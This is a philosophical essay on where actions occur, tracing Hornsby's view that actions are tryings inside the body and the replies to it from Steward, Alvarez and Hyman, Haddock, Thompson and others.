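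1. What the brother says is true. If the arm had stayed down, everyone would agree that she had tried, and he is not wrong just because it goes up.
2. His doubts are a fact about him and do not alter what she does.
3. So she would also have tried to raise her arm if he had not been there, or had known that the injection had worn off.
4. For any other intentional action, we can imagine an onlooker with similar doubts.
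5. So whenever people do something intentionally, they try to do it.

Hornsby states the conclusion cautiously in a passage quoted in the Brains Blog's *Are you trying?* (2016). She says that because we can "often" imagine such a person, we should believe, "defeasibly perhaps", that trying is integral to acting intentionally and not merely compatible with succeeding.

Step 4 needs support, since many actions seem too easy for anyone to doubt. Hornsby cites a 1973 article on trying by Brian O'Shaughnessy, who argued in *The Will* (1980) that no situation "bears a charmed life". Something could always go wrong, even when people tie their shoes. The Brains Blog asks why such a remote possibility should mean that everyone who ties a shoe is trying to. In the onlooker argument, the possibility of failure ensures only that someone could have doubts, and the woman tries whether or not anyone has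 them. The objection would be a good one if that possibility were supposed to create the trying.

Hornsby also cites an example of Arthur Danto's that needs no onlooker. I dial Jones's number, fail to reach him and say I will try again. The next time, he answers. I did the same thing both times, so if I was trying to reach him when I failed, I was also trying when I succeeded.

Someone who rejects the onlooker argument might compare "try" with "may". The brother could also say that his sister may not be able to raise her arm. His doubts do not alter what she does, but it doesn't follow that whenever any of us raises an arm, we may not be able to. "May" partly reports what the speaker knows, and perhaps "try" does too. But once the arm is up, the brother would stop saying that she may not be able to raise it, whereas he could still say, "She tried, and it worked." So "try" seems to describe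 the woman and not just his doubts.

### Odd but true

If people always try, we need to explain why it sounds wrong to say so. Hornsby refers to Paul Grice, who in 1961 distinguished what speakers say from what they imply by saying it. Cleveland, in *Trying and Mental Causation*, illustrates the distinction with a pizza. If I ate a whole pizza and tell you that I ate half of one, I mislead you, but what I say is true, because eating a whole pizza includes eating half of it. Similarly, if I tell you that a woman tried to raise her arm, you will assume that she failed or had some difficulty, because otherwise I would have said that she raised it.

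O'Shaughnessy's example is the remark that the president is sober this morning. It normally sounds odd because it suggests that on other mornings he is not, but it is a natural reply to someone who insists that he was drunk at breakfast. The remark is true whether or not anyone has accused him.

This gives Hornsby an answer to Wittgenstein, who wrote in §622 that when he raises his arm he does not usually try to raise it. He was right that we do not usually *say* that we try, but this may be because saying so would mislead people. It does not follow that we don't try. The man in §623 who says he will reach a house "at all costs" is promising great effort, but people can try to do something with hardly any effort.

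The Brains Blog describes a case in which this is less clear. A man's wife has told him to phone their son's teacher. He calls only once and does not get through. "You didn't even try," she says. He might admit this or reply, "I did, but not very hard." The Blog raises the question of whether anything could settle which reply is correct. On Hornsby's view, the second reply is correct, and the complaint is about effort. This seems right, because a parent who never picked up the phone would have deserved a different complaint.

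Even if people who act always try to, there may be no special kind of event that is a trying. Ludwig, in *Let me go and try*, argues that "she tried to open the door" just abbreviates "she did something with the intention of opening the door". She may have pushed it or turned a key, both of which are observable. In a fairly similar account from 1973, which Ludwig quotes, O'Shaughnessy said that trying consists in intentionally doing whatever one takes to be needed, provided the rest of the world cooperates. To find an event that is only a trying, Hornsby needs someone who tries to do something as simple as moving an arm and does nothing else as a means to it.

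### Trying without moving

Landry's patient, whose doctor held his numb arm still without his noticing, fits this description. Hornsby thinks it is natural to say that he tried to move his arm and failed. He was not pushing or pulling something else to move it, and when he opened his eyes he was surprised to find it where it had been. Candlish and Wilson (1988), in *Moving*, point out that such surprise is easy to explain if the person tried, since people are often surprised when they fail to do something they set out to do. A man who had not tried to move his arm would have expected to find it where he left it.

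The patient may still have tensed the muscles of his arm, so his trying might have extended that far. Paralysis rules this out. *Arm Raising and Arm Rising* refers to a discussion of a newly paralyzed man in Richard Taylor's *Action and Purpose* (1966). A man might lose the use of an arm overnight and, before he realizes it, try to turn off his alarm clock. No muscle in the arm would contract, but if his wife said that he just lay there, he could reply that he at least tried. According to Cleveland, people who have recently lost a limb sometimes say the same.

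The case is harder once the man knows that he is paralyzed. If a doctor tells him to try to move the arm, he may feel he has no idea how to begin. On Hornsby's account, people usually try to do something because they want to do it, so someone who is sure he can't move his arm usually has no reason to try. But she notes that a person may have some other motive for trying. Ludwig adapts an example from Hornsby's later work, in which someone tries to lift a stone just to show that she can't. The paralyzed man might likewise try in order to please the doctor, so knowing that he will fail need not make trying impossible.

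A trying that moves no muscle looks much like a volition. Gilbert Ryle had ridiculed volitions in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) by asking how many a person performs in reciting "Little Miss Muffet" backwards. Hornsby thought tryings had an advantage here, because "try" is "an ordinary enough word" and nobody doubts that people sometimes try. We therefore don't have to find tryings by looking inward, as Locke and James looked for the will. On Hornsby's view, a successful trying is the action itself, whereas a volition was supposed to come before the action and produce it. This is close to Wittgenstein's remark in §615 about willing, though he would hardly have located speaking or walking in the brain.

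Hornsby still faces a version of the question we asked Locke about volitions. If a woman's trying is an event inside her, what makes it something she does and not something that merely occurs in her? It would not help to say that she tried to try. Hornsby can reply that we already understand what it is for a person to try, and that the onlooker relied on this understanding. This is a reasonable place to start, but her theory then explains raising an arm by something already close to action.

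### Causes and verbs

An action whose effects extend far beyond the body helps show why someone might think that actions occur inside it. Pietroski (1998), in *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency*, discusses John Wilkes Booth, who shot Abraham Lincoln in a theater. Lincoln died the next day in a house across the street, and would have died even if Booth had dropped dead immediately after firing. So it seems that Booth had finished acting when he pulled the trigger, and that everything later was an effect of what he did.

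Davidson said that we only move our bodies and the rest is up to nature. Hornsby thinks that the same reasoning applies within the body. When a woman flicks her finger, her muscles and bones move after the signals have left her brain, and she does not have to do anything more. The reasoning fits a slow movement less well, because she has to keep guiding her arm as it rises, so her trying would have to last almost as long as the movement.

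Hornsby's first argument for locating actions inside the body relies on verbs like "move" and "melt". Steward sets it out as follows, with small changes.

1. A person moves her arm only if she causes it to move. The same rule holds for melting, waking and the other verbs in the group.
2. So her moving of her arm is an event that causes the arm's moving.
3. Whatever events cause the body to move presumably occur inside the body.
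4. So her moving of her arm occurs inside her body.
5. Some actions are movings of this kind.
6. So some actions occur inside the body.

Hornsby extends the claim to "all actions" by adding that people do everything else by moving their bodies or by some other equally basic action. On her view, doing these other things is not a further action.

According to Hornsby, the rule in step 1 is more than three hundred years old, and she knew of nobody who had questioned it. She defends the move to step 2 in an appendix to *Actions*, where the example is Rupert waking Rachel. Following Davidson, she treats sentences about actions as saying that certain events occurred. She then writes "Rupert woke Rachel" as

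(∃e)(∃f)(Action(Rupert, e) & Cause(e, f) & Wake up(Rachel, f)).

In words, some event *e* is an action of Rupert's, and *e* caused an event *f*, which is Rachel's waking up. If we replace Rupert with a woman and Rachel's waking with the rising of the woman's arm, then her raising of her arm is an event that causes her arm to rise.

In the rule, the cause is a person, whereas in the formula it is an event. This makes little difference when Rupert wakes Rachel by shaking her, since we can point to the shaking and then to the waking. It is less obvious that we can do the same when a woman raises her arm, because we do not ordinarily notice anything she did first that made it rise. Steward later attacked this step of the argument, but Pietroski uses the same group of verbs to support Hornsby's conclusion that actions are tryings that cause the body to move.

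Step 3 also needs a small restriction, because a nurse can cause a patient's arm to move from outside the patient's body, and in that case the patient does not move it. Candlish and Wilson disagree with Hornsby about where actions end, but they think step 3 is easy to repair.

### Clenching a fist

Another of Hornsby's arguments concerns muscles. An experimenter asks a woman to contract certain muscles in her forearm. She doesn't know how, so he tells her that they contract whenever she clenches her fist. She clenches it, and we are tempted to say that she contracted her muscles by clenching her fist.

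1. People can sometimes contract their muscles by clenching a fist.
2. When we say that someone does this, we mean that her action of clenching her fist causes her muscles to contract.
3. Whatever events cause muscles to contract presumably occur inside the body.
4. So her action of clenching her fist occurs inside her body.

The distinction matters because of the order of events. The woman's clenching of her fist causes her muscles to contract, and they contract before the fist closes. If the clenching were the same event as the closing, a later event would have caused an earlier one. Richard Taylor and Georg Henrik von Wright had both raised this puzzle about backward causation. Hornsby solves it by separating the transitive clenching from the intransitive one. The woman's clenching comes first, then the muscles contract, and then the fist closes.

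Hornsby objects to the view that the action is the whole process, from the activity in the brain to the closed fist. On that view, the action would cause the contraction, and the contraction would cause the closing of the fist, which is part of that same action. She writes that this "does sound like a causal loop".

Steward notes that Hornsby was careful about the first step. Later in *Actions*, Hornsby is inclined to deny that anyone ever contracts muscles by clenching a fist. But she does not think the puzzle depends on the experimenter, because everyone who clenches a fist makes some muscles contract before the fist closes, whatever their purpose.

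The muscle argument relies on step 2 of the argument about verbs, the claim that contracting something, in the transitive sense, is an event that causes it to contract. If a woman contracts her muscles by clenching her fist, then on Anscombe's and Davidson's view her contracting and her clenching are one action. But we can conclude that this action caused the muscles to contract only if we already accept step 2. The muscle argument does add that if a fist-clenching causes the contraction, the clenching has to start before any part of the hand has moved.

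### What comes first for the agent

In the experiment, the contraction of the woman's muscles causes her fist to clench, but she plans to contract her muscles by clenching her fist. Hornsby uses this contrast to separate two senses in which something a person does may be "basic". It is causally basic if it comes first in the chain of causes, and teleologically basic if it comes first in the person's plan, as something she can do without knowing how to do it by doing something else.

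Hornsby looks back on the idea in a later paper, *Knowledge and Abilities in Action*, and explains why some things must be teleologically basic. Ann turns on a light by flipping a switch, and she flips the switch by moving her finger. If she needed a belief about how to do each of these things by doing another, she would need endless beliefs to do anything at all. So there must be some things she can simply do. Walking may be basic for someone who never thinks about lifting each leg, so the basic things are not always the smallest movements.

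The order of a plan may even be the reverse of the order of events. Candlish and Wilson observe that a golfer can get a swing right by concentrating on the follow-through, which happens after the ball has gone. So Hornsby can say that raising an arm begins in the brain without suggesting that people raise their arms by first doing something to their brains. Wittgenstein's remarks about levers therefore don't count against her view, since it doesn't require anyone to choose an inner event in order to raise an arm.

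### From trying to the inside of the body

The last of the three arguments that Steward finds in *Actions* combines the onlooker with Landry's patient.

1. Whenever people do something intentionally, they try to do it.
2. People can also try to move when no movement follows.
3. A trying of this kind does not reach the surface of the body, so it occurs inside.
4. Successful tryings occur in the same place as unsuccessful ones.
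5. A successful trying is the same event as the action.
6. So actions occur inside the body.

Most of the difficulty lies in step 4. Landry's patient shows where a trying occurs when the arm is held down, but not where it occurs when the arm goes up. As Candlish and Wilson reconstruct Hornsby's reason, an attempt's success is a matter of chance, in the sense that the very same attempt could have failed. If the woman at the bus stop had suddenly become paralyzed, her attempt to raise her arm would still have occurred, but her arm would not have risen. On this reasoning, the rising is not part of her attempt even when she succeeds.

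This would follow if an event could never have a part that it might have lacked. Candlish and Wilson reject that assumption.

O'Shaughnessy accepted much of what leads up to step 4. He agreed that trying is present in every intentional action, and he used cases of unexpected paralysis to show that trying begins in the brain. But in *The Will* he held that a successful trying extends outward to include the arm's rising. He thought it absurd to suppose that walking causes one's legs to move, or that running and chopping take place only in the brain. *Arm Raising and Arm Rising* says in a note that Hornsby disagrees with him about what arm raisings are.

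Candlish and Wilson think Hornsby's theory could survive these objections. "My walking caused my legs to move" sounds absurd, but "my trying to walk caused my legs to move" does not, and on her theory both describe the same events. An event in the brain of a cook who is in the kitchen also happens in the kitchen, so we can still say that the chopping took place there. These replies make the theory sound less strange, but they don't remove its strangest claim, that the chopping is over before the knife has moved. Candlish and Wilson themselves say that anyone not in the grip of a theory would find it absurd that actions stop inside the body.

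### The six cases

Hornsby's theory gives these answers about the cases we began with.

| Case | Does the person try? | Does the trying make the arm move? | Does the person move the arm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary raising | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lifted arm | No | No | No |
| Spasm | No | No | No |
| Limp arm | No | No | No |
| Deliberate drop | Yes | Yes, by relaxing the muscles | Yes |
| Landry's patient | Yes | No | No |

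The spasm shows that an event inside the body need not be an action. A spasm, like an ordinary raising of the arm, has causes in the nerves and muscles. It differs because none of those causes is the person's trying to raise her arm.

The deliberate drop is a harder case for Hornsby's theory than it appears in the table. An onlooker who thought the woman's elbow had locked could say that she will try to let her arm fall, so the argument for trying applies to her. But she was already trying to hold the arm up, and all she does now is stop. Hornsby's theory needs an event of trying to let go, which causes the muscles to relax. If the earlier trying merely ends, it is not clear that there is such an event.

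The theory handles well the case of the patient who decided to let his numb, paralyzed arm drop just as the nurse happened to let go of it. He tried to let it drop, but his trying did not cause it to fall. The theory also handles the climber well. His desire made his grip loosen, but he was not trying to loosen it, so he did not let go intentionally. In the climber's case, at least, we don't have to describe the right kind of path from a desire to a movement.

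But the same trouble can arise later in the chain. A woman recovering from a stroke tries to raise her arm, and no muscle in it contracts. Her therapist sees the strain on her face and lifts the arm for her. The arm goes up because she tried to raise it, but she does not raise it. So Hornsby, like Davidson, must say that the trying has to cause the movement in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" has to exclude fewer cases in her theory, because nothing that happens before the person tries can count as a raising.

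Hornsby's account can describe what Landry's patient did, which Davidson's could not. Yet she says that in such a case there is a trying and "no action at all". This is awkward for her, since "He tried to move his arm" is a good answer to "What did he do?" She can reply that "He snored" also answers that question, though snoring is not an action. But the patient, unlike someone snoring, tried on purpose, because his doctor had asked him to.

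Her view also implies that an event in the man's brain would have been a raising of his arm if Landry had let go. This is less strange than it sounds, because whether Booth's pulling the trigger was a killing also depended on what happened afterward. If the bullet had missed Lincoln, the same movement of Booth's finger would not have been a killing.

### What an observer sees

On Hornsby's theory, when a passenger on the bus sees the woman's arm go up, he sees an intransitive movement, which is an effect of her action. The action itself happened slightly earlier, inside her body. Zárdai says in *Agents in Movement* that, on this theory, other people see only the results of what we do, while our actions are hidden.

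So a film of a woman lowering her arm and a film of a paralyzed arm falling would both show effects. Only the woman's movement results from a trying, but the two movements might match exactly. A difference between the films could be evidence that the woman was acting, but it would not be what makes her movement an action. A trying can also occur without any movement, as when Landry's patient tried to move his limb and an observer would have seen only that it stayed still.

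O'Shaughnessy objected that physical actions would then not be immediately visible. Candlish and Wilson reply that he uses "see" in a very narrow sense, in which we do not immediately see most of the things we ordinarily say we see. Hornsby's theory also does not imply that other people must guess what we are doing. The passenger sees a bus stop, an approaching bus and a rising arm, and has very good reason to believe that the woman raised it.

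On Candlish and Wilson's reading, a trying is an event in the brain. Even with a better instrument, an observer could not find the action directly, because a recording of brain activity would not show which part of it was the trying. To identify that part, researchers would have to compare recordings with the movements that followed, or with what people said they were trying to do.

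## Replies to Hornsby and doubts about the subtraction, 1981 to today

Hornsby's critics quickly objected that she had put actions in the wrong place. Steward reports that Colin McGinn, in *The Character of Mind* (1982), complained that Hornsby had turned actions into inner events invisible to the naked eye. Gary Watson wrote in the same year that her account shares a fault with dualism, because it makes a person's relation to her body like a captain's relation to a ship.

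McGinn's complaint is about observers, while Watson's is about the agent. If a woman has finished raising her arm before the arm moves, its going up seems to be something she has set off rather than something she is doing, much as a captain turns the wheel and then the ship turns. A window in her skull might let observers see the action, but the arm's movement would still seem to be something she had only set off.

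Hornsby had foreseen the first complaint. In *Actions* she suggested that we might see an action by seeing the place where it occurs, the person whose action it is, or its effects. Alvarez and Hyman reject all three suggestions. If a door opens inside a house while you are looking at the house from the street, you have not seen the door open, and you do not see an engine's pistons move when you see the car accelerate. The second comparison is less decisive, because people do say they saw the wind bend a tree when they saw only the tree move. But they are claiming to have seen the wind bending the tree, not some earlier event hidden in the wind.

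### Causings and causes

Steward thinks we can say something similar about people and keep most of Hornsby's theory. She accepts that many actions are transitive movements and that all actions are tryings, and denies only that actions occur inside the body.

Steward begins by arguing that actions are visible. We rarely say "I saw her raising of her arm", but we rarely say "I saw a rolling of the ball" either, and nobody concludes that the rolling of a ball is invisible. If you saw the ball roll, you saw a rolling, and if you saw the sun melt the ice, you saw a melting of the ice by the sun. So if you saw Jones raise his arm, it seems you saw a raising. Steward admits that we could give up this pattern of inference if we had a good enough reason to think that actions are hidden, so her case depends on answering Hornsby's arguments.

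In her argument about verbs, Hornsby infers that because a person causes her arm to move, the person's moving of her arm is an event that causes the arm's movement. Steward thinks it follows only that the person's moving of her arm is her *causing* of its movement. A nerve signal might be a cause of the movement, but a causing of the movement is an event of something's bringing the movement about, so it must be a causing *by* something, such as a person or a machine.

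Steward illustrates the difference with a washing machine spinning clothes. Inside it, switches click and circuits close, and these events help cause the clothes to spin. But no one of these events, nor all of them together, is the machine's spinning of the clothes, because it is the whole machine that spins them. You can also watch the machine spin the clothes without seeing a single switch.

If actions are causings, Hornsby's argument needs a different third step. She had said that whatever events cause the body to move presumably occur inside it, which is plausible because physiologists find such events there. She would now have to say that all *causings* of bodily movements occur inside the body, and physiology doesn't support that. Perhaps a muscle's causing of a movement occurs where the muscle is, but by the same reasoning a woman's causing of a movement occurs where she is, at the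 bus stop.

Steward's distinction also helps her answer Hornsby's argument that a woman's clenching her fist must come before her muscles contract. Steward replies that a causing need not come before what it brings about. A footballer's kicking a ball naturally includes the follow-through, so it continues after the ball has left. Similarly, the woman's causing her muscles to contract can be the same action as her clenching her fist, and can last until the fist is closed.

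Steward denies that the closing of the fist is part of the action, though that would be a simpler explanation of why the action lasts that long. She denies it because she wants to keep Anscombe's and Davidson's view that one action can have many descriptions. Suppose Peter gets his teacher's attention by raising his arm. If each action included its effect, getting the teacher's attention would include the teacher's noticing and raising his arm would not, so Peter would have performed two actions. Steward therefore has to hold that the raising of an arm goes on for as long as the arm is rising, and in much the same place, but does not include the rising.

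Alec Hinshelwood asked how we could see the raising if it is distinct from the rising, which we plainly see. In her *Reply to Alec Hinshelwood*, Steward answers that we look in the same place for both, as we do for a statue and the lump of clay it is made of. Squashing the clay would destroy the statue but not the lump, so they are different things. Likewise, someone may raise his arm eagerly to answer a quiz question, but an arm cannot rise eagerly.

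Davidson could reply that "eagerly" describes the contestant's state of mind, not a second event. "Intentionally" works similarly. Oedipus struck a man intentionally and his father unintentionally, but we do not conclude that there were two blows. Steward herself is not certain that the raising and the rising are separate events. She concedes to Hinshelwood that a person who causes her arm to move may not thereby cause an *event* of its moving.

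Landry's patient presents a different difficulty, because his limb stayed still and so there was no movement for him to cause. Steward says that his trying occurred where he was, and that we need not locate it more exactly. She also suggests, though she is not sure the suggestion can be sustained, that an onlooker may have seen the trying without realizing it. If you see someone lying on the ground, run for help, and then learn that he was pretending to be dead, you did see him pretending, although you could not have told this from a case in which he was doing nothing. But the man pretends to be dead by lying still, which you can see, whereas Landry's patient was not trying to keep his limb still.

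Her theory does better with Watson's complaint because, on it, the woman at the bus stop is still raising her arm while it goes up, unlike a captain who has turned the wheel and is waiting for the ship to turn.

### Actions that are not events

Alvarez and Hyman agree that to raise an arm is to cause it to rise, but they deny that the causing is an event.

1. If a person's raising of her arm is an event, it is either the arm's rising or a cause of the arm's rising.
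2. It is not the arm's rising, because causing something is different from the thing caused.
3. If it is a cause of the arm's rising, it is either an event inside her body or an event with no location.
4. In neither case could we see it without special apparatus.
5. But we often see people raise their arms, and when we do, we see actions.
6. So a person's raising of her arm is not an event.

Steward could reject step 1, because she thinks the raising is an event in the same place as the rising but is neither the rising nor one of its causes. Alvarez and Hyman mention some philosophers who reject the step because they think an action is a larger event that has the movement as a part.

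Alvarez and Hyman hold that an action is the exercise of a power to cause an event. Following von Wright, they call that event the action's *result*, as a death is the result of a killing, and call the effects of the result the action's *consequences*. If Jessica opens a trap by pulling a lever, the lever's motion is the result of her pulling the lever. The trap's opening is a consequence of her pulling the lever and the result of her opening the trap. Actions are the same, on their view, only if their results are the same event, so Jessica performs two actions. This conflicts with Anscombe's claim that the man at the pump performs one action with four descriptions, since the movement of the pump handle and the deaths in the house are different events.

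Someone might object that the arm's rising has two rival causes, the woman and an event in her nervous system. Alvarez and Hyman reply that a chemist who describes what happens when an acid corrodes metal is explaining the acid's power to corrode, not identifying a rival cause. Similarly, a physiologist can explain how a woman is able to raise her arm. This seems right, and it means a physiological explanation of an arm's movement cannot by itself show that the person did not move it.

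Hyman later added an argument that a causing is never a cause. If an explosion's rocking of a building were a further event that made the building rock, then that event would rock the building too. Its rocking of the building would be yet another event, and so on without end. This argument counts against Hornsby's inference from "she caused her arm to move" to "her moving of it was a cause of its movement", which Hyman calls a startling non sequitur. Steward can accept the argument, since she also denies that causings are causes.

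Hyman then answers Wittgenstein's question by saying that the remainder is the fact that I caused my arm to move, and he writes that "nothing could be simpler."

The answer is true, but it does not separate all the cases we want to separate. Suppose the man whose paralyzed arm rose whenever he yawned learned to make himself yawn in order to get his arm up. He would then have caused it to rise. Hyman holds that to move something is to cause it to move, whatever the means, so he should say that the man raised his arm. Perhaps the man did, much as someone can raise her right arm with her left, but "he caused it to rise" does not explain how this differs from an ordinary raising. And when the man yawns without meaning to, we have to decide whether *he* caused the arm to rise or only his muscles did, which is the original question again. Hyman might not object, because he says that his definition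 of action shows how the idea is connected with ideas such as power and change, and does not break it down into simpler ones.

### What Hornsby gave up

Hornsby herself came to think that actions are not among the events that physiologists study. Steward describes an argument for this from Hornsby's essay *Agency and causal explanation* (1993), in which Peter switches on a kettle. Nerve cells fire, muscles contract, his finger moves, the switch goes on and the element heats up. Hornsby asks how much of this series makes up the action. Even if researchers could identify the first brain event that belonged to the action, it is hard to see what experiment could show where the action ends and its effects begin. She concludes that the action is not in the series. We can pick it out only from what she calls the personal point of view, which means seeing Peter as someone who does things for reasons.

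Steward finds this argument very powerful and thinks it conflicts with Hornsby's book. The problem is that anything that happens inside a body should be available to someone who studies only the body, and that person will find nerve cells and muscles but nobody doing anything for a reason. The action's lack of exact boundaries is not the problem, since a wedding can take place inside a church even if nobody can say whether the guests' behavior is part of the wedding.

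Hornsby's argument may prove less than she thinks. Someone who knew the position and speed of every car on a road, but lacked the concept of a traffic jam, could not say which of the cars' movements belonged to one. Yet a traffic jam consists only of cars. Similarly, Peter's action could consist of physiological events even if we cannot identify those events through physiology.

In *Simple Mindedness* (1997), according to Alvarez and Hyman, Hornsby withdrew the claim that actions occur inside the body but continued to hold that a person's moving of her body causes the body's movement. She also argued that nothing important depends on whether actions are visible, because we may have no firm opinion on that question apart from our theories. Alvarez and Hyman reply that if you see a man salute an officer, you see a salute, and a salute is an action.

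By this time Hornsby's main target had become the standard story, the view developed from Davidson's theory that actions are bodily movements caused by beliefs and desires. Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, objects that this story leaves agents out. In one example, a person who does not want to be disturbed lets the telephone ring. The person does this intentionally and for a reason, but there is no event that is the letting it ring. In another example, a woman spoils a show because she wants revenge on the producer. She may have put a sleeping tablet in the leading performer's drink, or she may have failed to turn up. "Because she wanted revenge" explains what she did equally well in both cases, though in the second there is no bodily movement for her desire to have caused.

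These examples help to explain the deliberate drop. Hornsby can now say that the woman let her arm fall because she wanted to rest her shoulder, without positing an event of trying to let go, as her 1980 theory required. A defender of the standard story might answer that it was meant to cover only movements, and that omissions need a separate account. But "because she wanted to" would then explain a push in one way and a release in another, and nothing in how we use those words suggests that it does.

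In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby returns to the raising of an arm. She says that someone raises her arm intentionally if and only if:

- she tries to raise it;
- in trying, she exercises her capacity to raise it; and
- her arm consequently rises because she tries to raise it.

The second condition deals with the stroke patient whose therapist saw her straining and lifted the arm for her. The arm rose because she tried, but she did not exercise a capacity to raise it. Hornsby uses a similar case in which a neuroscientist intervenes between the trying and the movement.

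Hornsby admits that her account is circular, since it explains raising an arm by the capacity to raise an arm, but she thinks we should expect no more. Still, the account distinguishes paralysis, which destroys the capacity, from having the arm held down, which thwarts it. It also excludes the movements in anarchic hand syndrome, a rare result of brain injury in which a person's hand moves against her will, because she is not exercising the capacity. But the account cannot help anyone decide whether a particular movement was an exercise of the capacity, so it does not replace the missing explanation of "in the right way".

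### Two kinds of rising

In 2005 Adrian Haddock argued that Hornsby had not escaped Watson's complaint. If a woman's action causes her arm to rise, then her action is distinct from what her arm does, whether or not we say that the action occurs inside her. Haddock preferred to say, as Davidson had, that her raising of her arm is the same event as the arm's rising. But he rejected Davidson's assumption that an event of the same basic kind occurs when a nurse lifts the arm.

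Haddock took the idea from disjunctivism, a theory of perception. Suppose one traveler sees an oasis and another hallucinates one, and neither can tell which is happening to her. Disjunctivists say that when it looks to someone as if there is an oasis ahead, *either* she is seeing an oasis *or* it merely seems to her that she is, and the two cases share no more basic experience. They reject the view, held by many philosophers, that both travelers have the same kind of experience and only its causes differ. Haddock and Macpherson discuss how philosophers have begun to apply disjunctivism to action, alongside its established uses for perception and knowledge.

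Applied to arms, the view is that when someone's arm goes up, either she is raising it or it is merely going up, as it does when a nurse lifts it or a spasm moves it. "Her arm is going up" is true in both cases, just as "it is colored" is true of both a red cup and a blue one. But a red cup is not a merely colored cup with something added, and according to Haddock, the rising of a raised arm is likewise not a neutral rising with something added. If so, the subtraction question rests on a mistake, because taking away the arm's going up would not leave a separate remainder.

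Hornsby also adopted a form of disjunctivism in *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons*, but about reasons. In *Agency and Actions* she still refused to equate a person's moving her leg with the leg's movement.

Haddock's view answers both complaints from 1982. When the passenger on the bus sees the woman's arm go up, he sees her action, and there is no gap between what she does and what her arm does. But we can still ask why a given movement belongs to one kind rather than the other. When the spasm lifted the gymnastics pupil's arm just before she was going to raise it, the movement was passive. If it was passive because of what caused it, Haddock's view is closer to Davidson's than it first appears. If it was passive because she was not exercising her capacity to raise her arm, he needs something like Hornsby's circular account.

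There are also cases in between. Suppose a patient recovering from a stroke raises her arm with her therapist's help, and each supplies half the force. The arm goes up once, and both of them seem to be raising it. Over the following weeks the therapist does less and less. This suggests that how far a movement is someone's own can be a matter of degree, which is easier to understand if it depends on how much that person contributes to it. The case does not refute the view, since colors also shade into one another.

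### Actions in progress

Some philosophers think the subtraction goes wrong even earlier, because it starts with a finished movement. We don't say that a woman raised her arm until she has finished raising it. Before that she *was raising* it, which could have been true even if someone had caught her arm halfway.

In *Life and Action* (2008), Michael Thompson developed this idea from Anscombe's work. He thinks we often explain one thing a person does by another thing she is doing. For example, the woman is raising her arm because she is stopping a bus. For Thompson, a person does something intentionally if and only if she does something else because she is doing it. So the woman stops the bus intentionally, since she raises her arm because she is stopping it. To show that she also raises her arm intentionally, he needs something further she does because she is raising her arm.

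He finds it in the earlier part of the movement. In *Basic Activity*, Hornsby quotes his argument about a man who pushes a stone from one place to another. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The man intentionally pushes the stone from *α* to *ω*.
2. *β* is about halfway along the path. As he sets off, he is pushing the stone to *β* as truly as he is pushing it to *ω*.
3. He pushes it to *β* because he is pushing it to *ω*, so he pushes it to *β* intentionally.
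4. The same reasoning applies to the point halfway to *β*, and so on.
5. So every intentional act of moving something somewhere begins with a shorter act of the same kind.

If this is right, every part of an action, however small, is something the person intentionally does and never a mere movement that she has set off. Douglas Lavin uses a similar argument against the idea that some actions are basic. Hornsby reports that Lavin associates that idea with the picture of intentional action as the "arithmetic sum" of a mere happening and something else. Zárdai lists Anton Ford among the philosophers who have challenged Davidson's related claim that we never do more than move our bodies.

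Hornsby agrees that philosophers have neglected actions in progress, but she rejects Thompson's argument. The man may have no idea where a given point *δ* on the stone's path is, and if someone had told him to push the stone there, he would first have had to find out. So he did not intentionally push it to *δ*, although he was pushing it intentionally as it passed that point. This objection is convincing. A woman who raises her arm to stop a bus does not intentionally raise it to an angle of 37 degrees on the way up.

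Using the example of four runners, Hornsby concludes that ongoing activity is not a series of small actions. She compares it to a liquid, of which there can be more or less, whereas completed actions can be counted.

| Runner | What happened | Was she running a mile on purpose? | Did she run a mile on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | She set out to run a mile but twisted her ankle and stopped | Yes, for a while | No |
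| Beth | She set out to run a mile and did so | Yes | Yes |
| Clare | She decided on a mile after running a quarter of one | Only after she decided | Yes |
| Dawn | She ran until she was out of breath, which happened to be after a mile | No | No |

Someone who considers only completed actions would leave out what Ann was doing, and what the woman was doing before someone caught her arm halfway. But Landry's patient differs from Ann because his limb never started to move. It is doubtful that he was raising it even for a moment, so we still need to say that he was trying to.

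Rowland Stout uses the idea of a process to reject Hornsby's claim that the moving of a finger comes before the finger's movement. In a passage that Zárdai quotes, Stout describes the sea washing away a sandcastle. The sea causes the collapse, but it has not finished washing the sandcastle away before the collapse happens, since the collapse is part of the process. Stout thinks the movement of a finger is likewise part of the process of someone's moving it. This avoids Watson's complaint without denying that the person causes the movement.

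Zárdai goes further and denies that a simple action divides into a cause and an effect. He says that a person's raising her arm is the activation of her ability to raise it, and that this activation includes the arm's going up. He also counts some unintentional movements as actions, such as stretching on waking or automatically raising an arm to keep a football from hitting one's face. Raising an arm in this way is close to a reflex, so his account may include more than intentional movements.

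These views describe action well, but they do not yet distinguish the woman from the sea, which is also engaged in a process, or her raising of an arm from a spasm, which also has earlier and later stages. The difference may be that the woman is keeping her movement on course. If a branch were in the way, she would move her arm around it, and if the bus drove past, she would stop. This is Frankfurt's idea of guidance, which describes what the movement depends on as it happens. So someone who refuses to divide an action into a movement and an inner act may still need to know what controls the movement.

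### Why the two arms look alike

The best reply on behalf of the causal theory starts from how similar the movements can be. Suppose a machine records the path and speed of a woman's arm as she raises it. She then lets the arm go limp, and the machine lifts it along the same path at the same speed. Films showing only the arm might look the same. If a glass were in the way, the arm would hit it at the same point and speed both times. The obvious explanation is that the same kind of movement occurred twice with different causes. If Haddock is right that the two risings have no neutral event in common, it may seem mysterious that they look the same and that the arm would hit the glass in the same way.

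Haddock's side can answer that things may look alike because they share some properties, even if no neutral thing is present in both. From a boat, a dolphin's back and fin can look like a shark's. Their similar shapes explain why people confuse them, but nobody thinks a dolphin is a neutral finned animal with something added. Similarly, the two risings share a path and speed, which is enough to explain the matching films and the collision with the glass.

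The causal theorist can instead compare a raised arm and a lifted arm to a real coin and a forgery made of the same metal with the same stamp. The two coins share something neutral, a stamped metal disk, and differ only in where the disk came from. So we have to ask whether the two arms differ as these coins do, or as a dolphin differs from a shark.

The difference between the woman raising her arm and the machine lifting it is more than a difference in history, as Frankfurt argued. A coin's origin is entirely in the past, whereas the woman's control over her arm continues while the arm moves. If someone shouted "Stop!" when the arm was halfway up, she could stop it if she were raising it herself, but if the machine were lifting it, whether it stopped would depend on the machine. The difference depends on how the arm's movement is connected to the rest of her, so unlike the differences between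 a dolphin and a shark, it need not be in what people are looking at.

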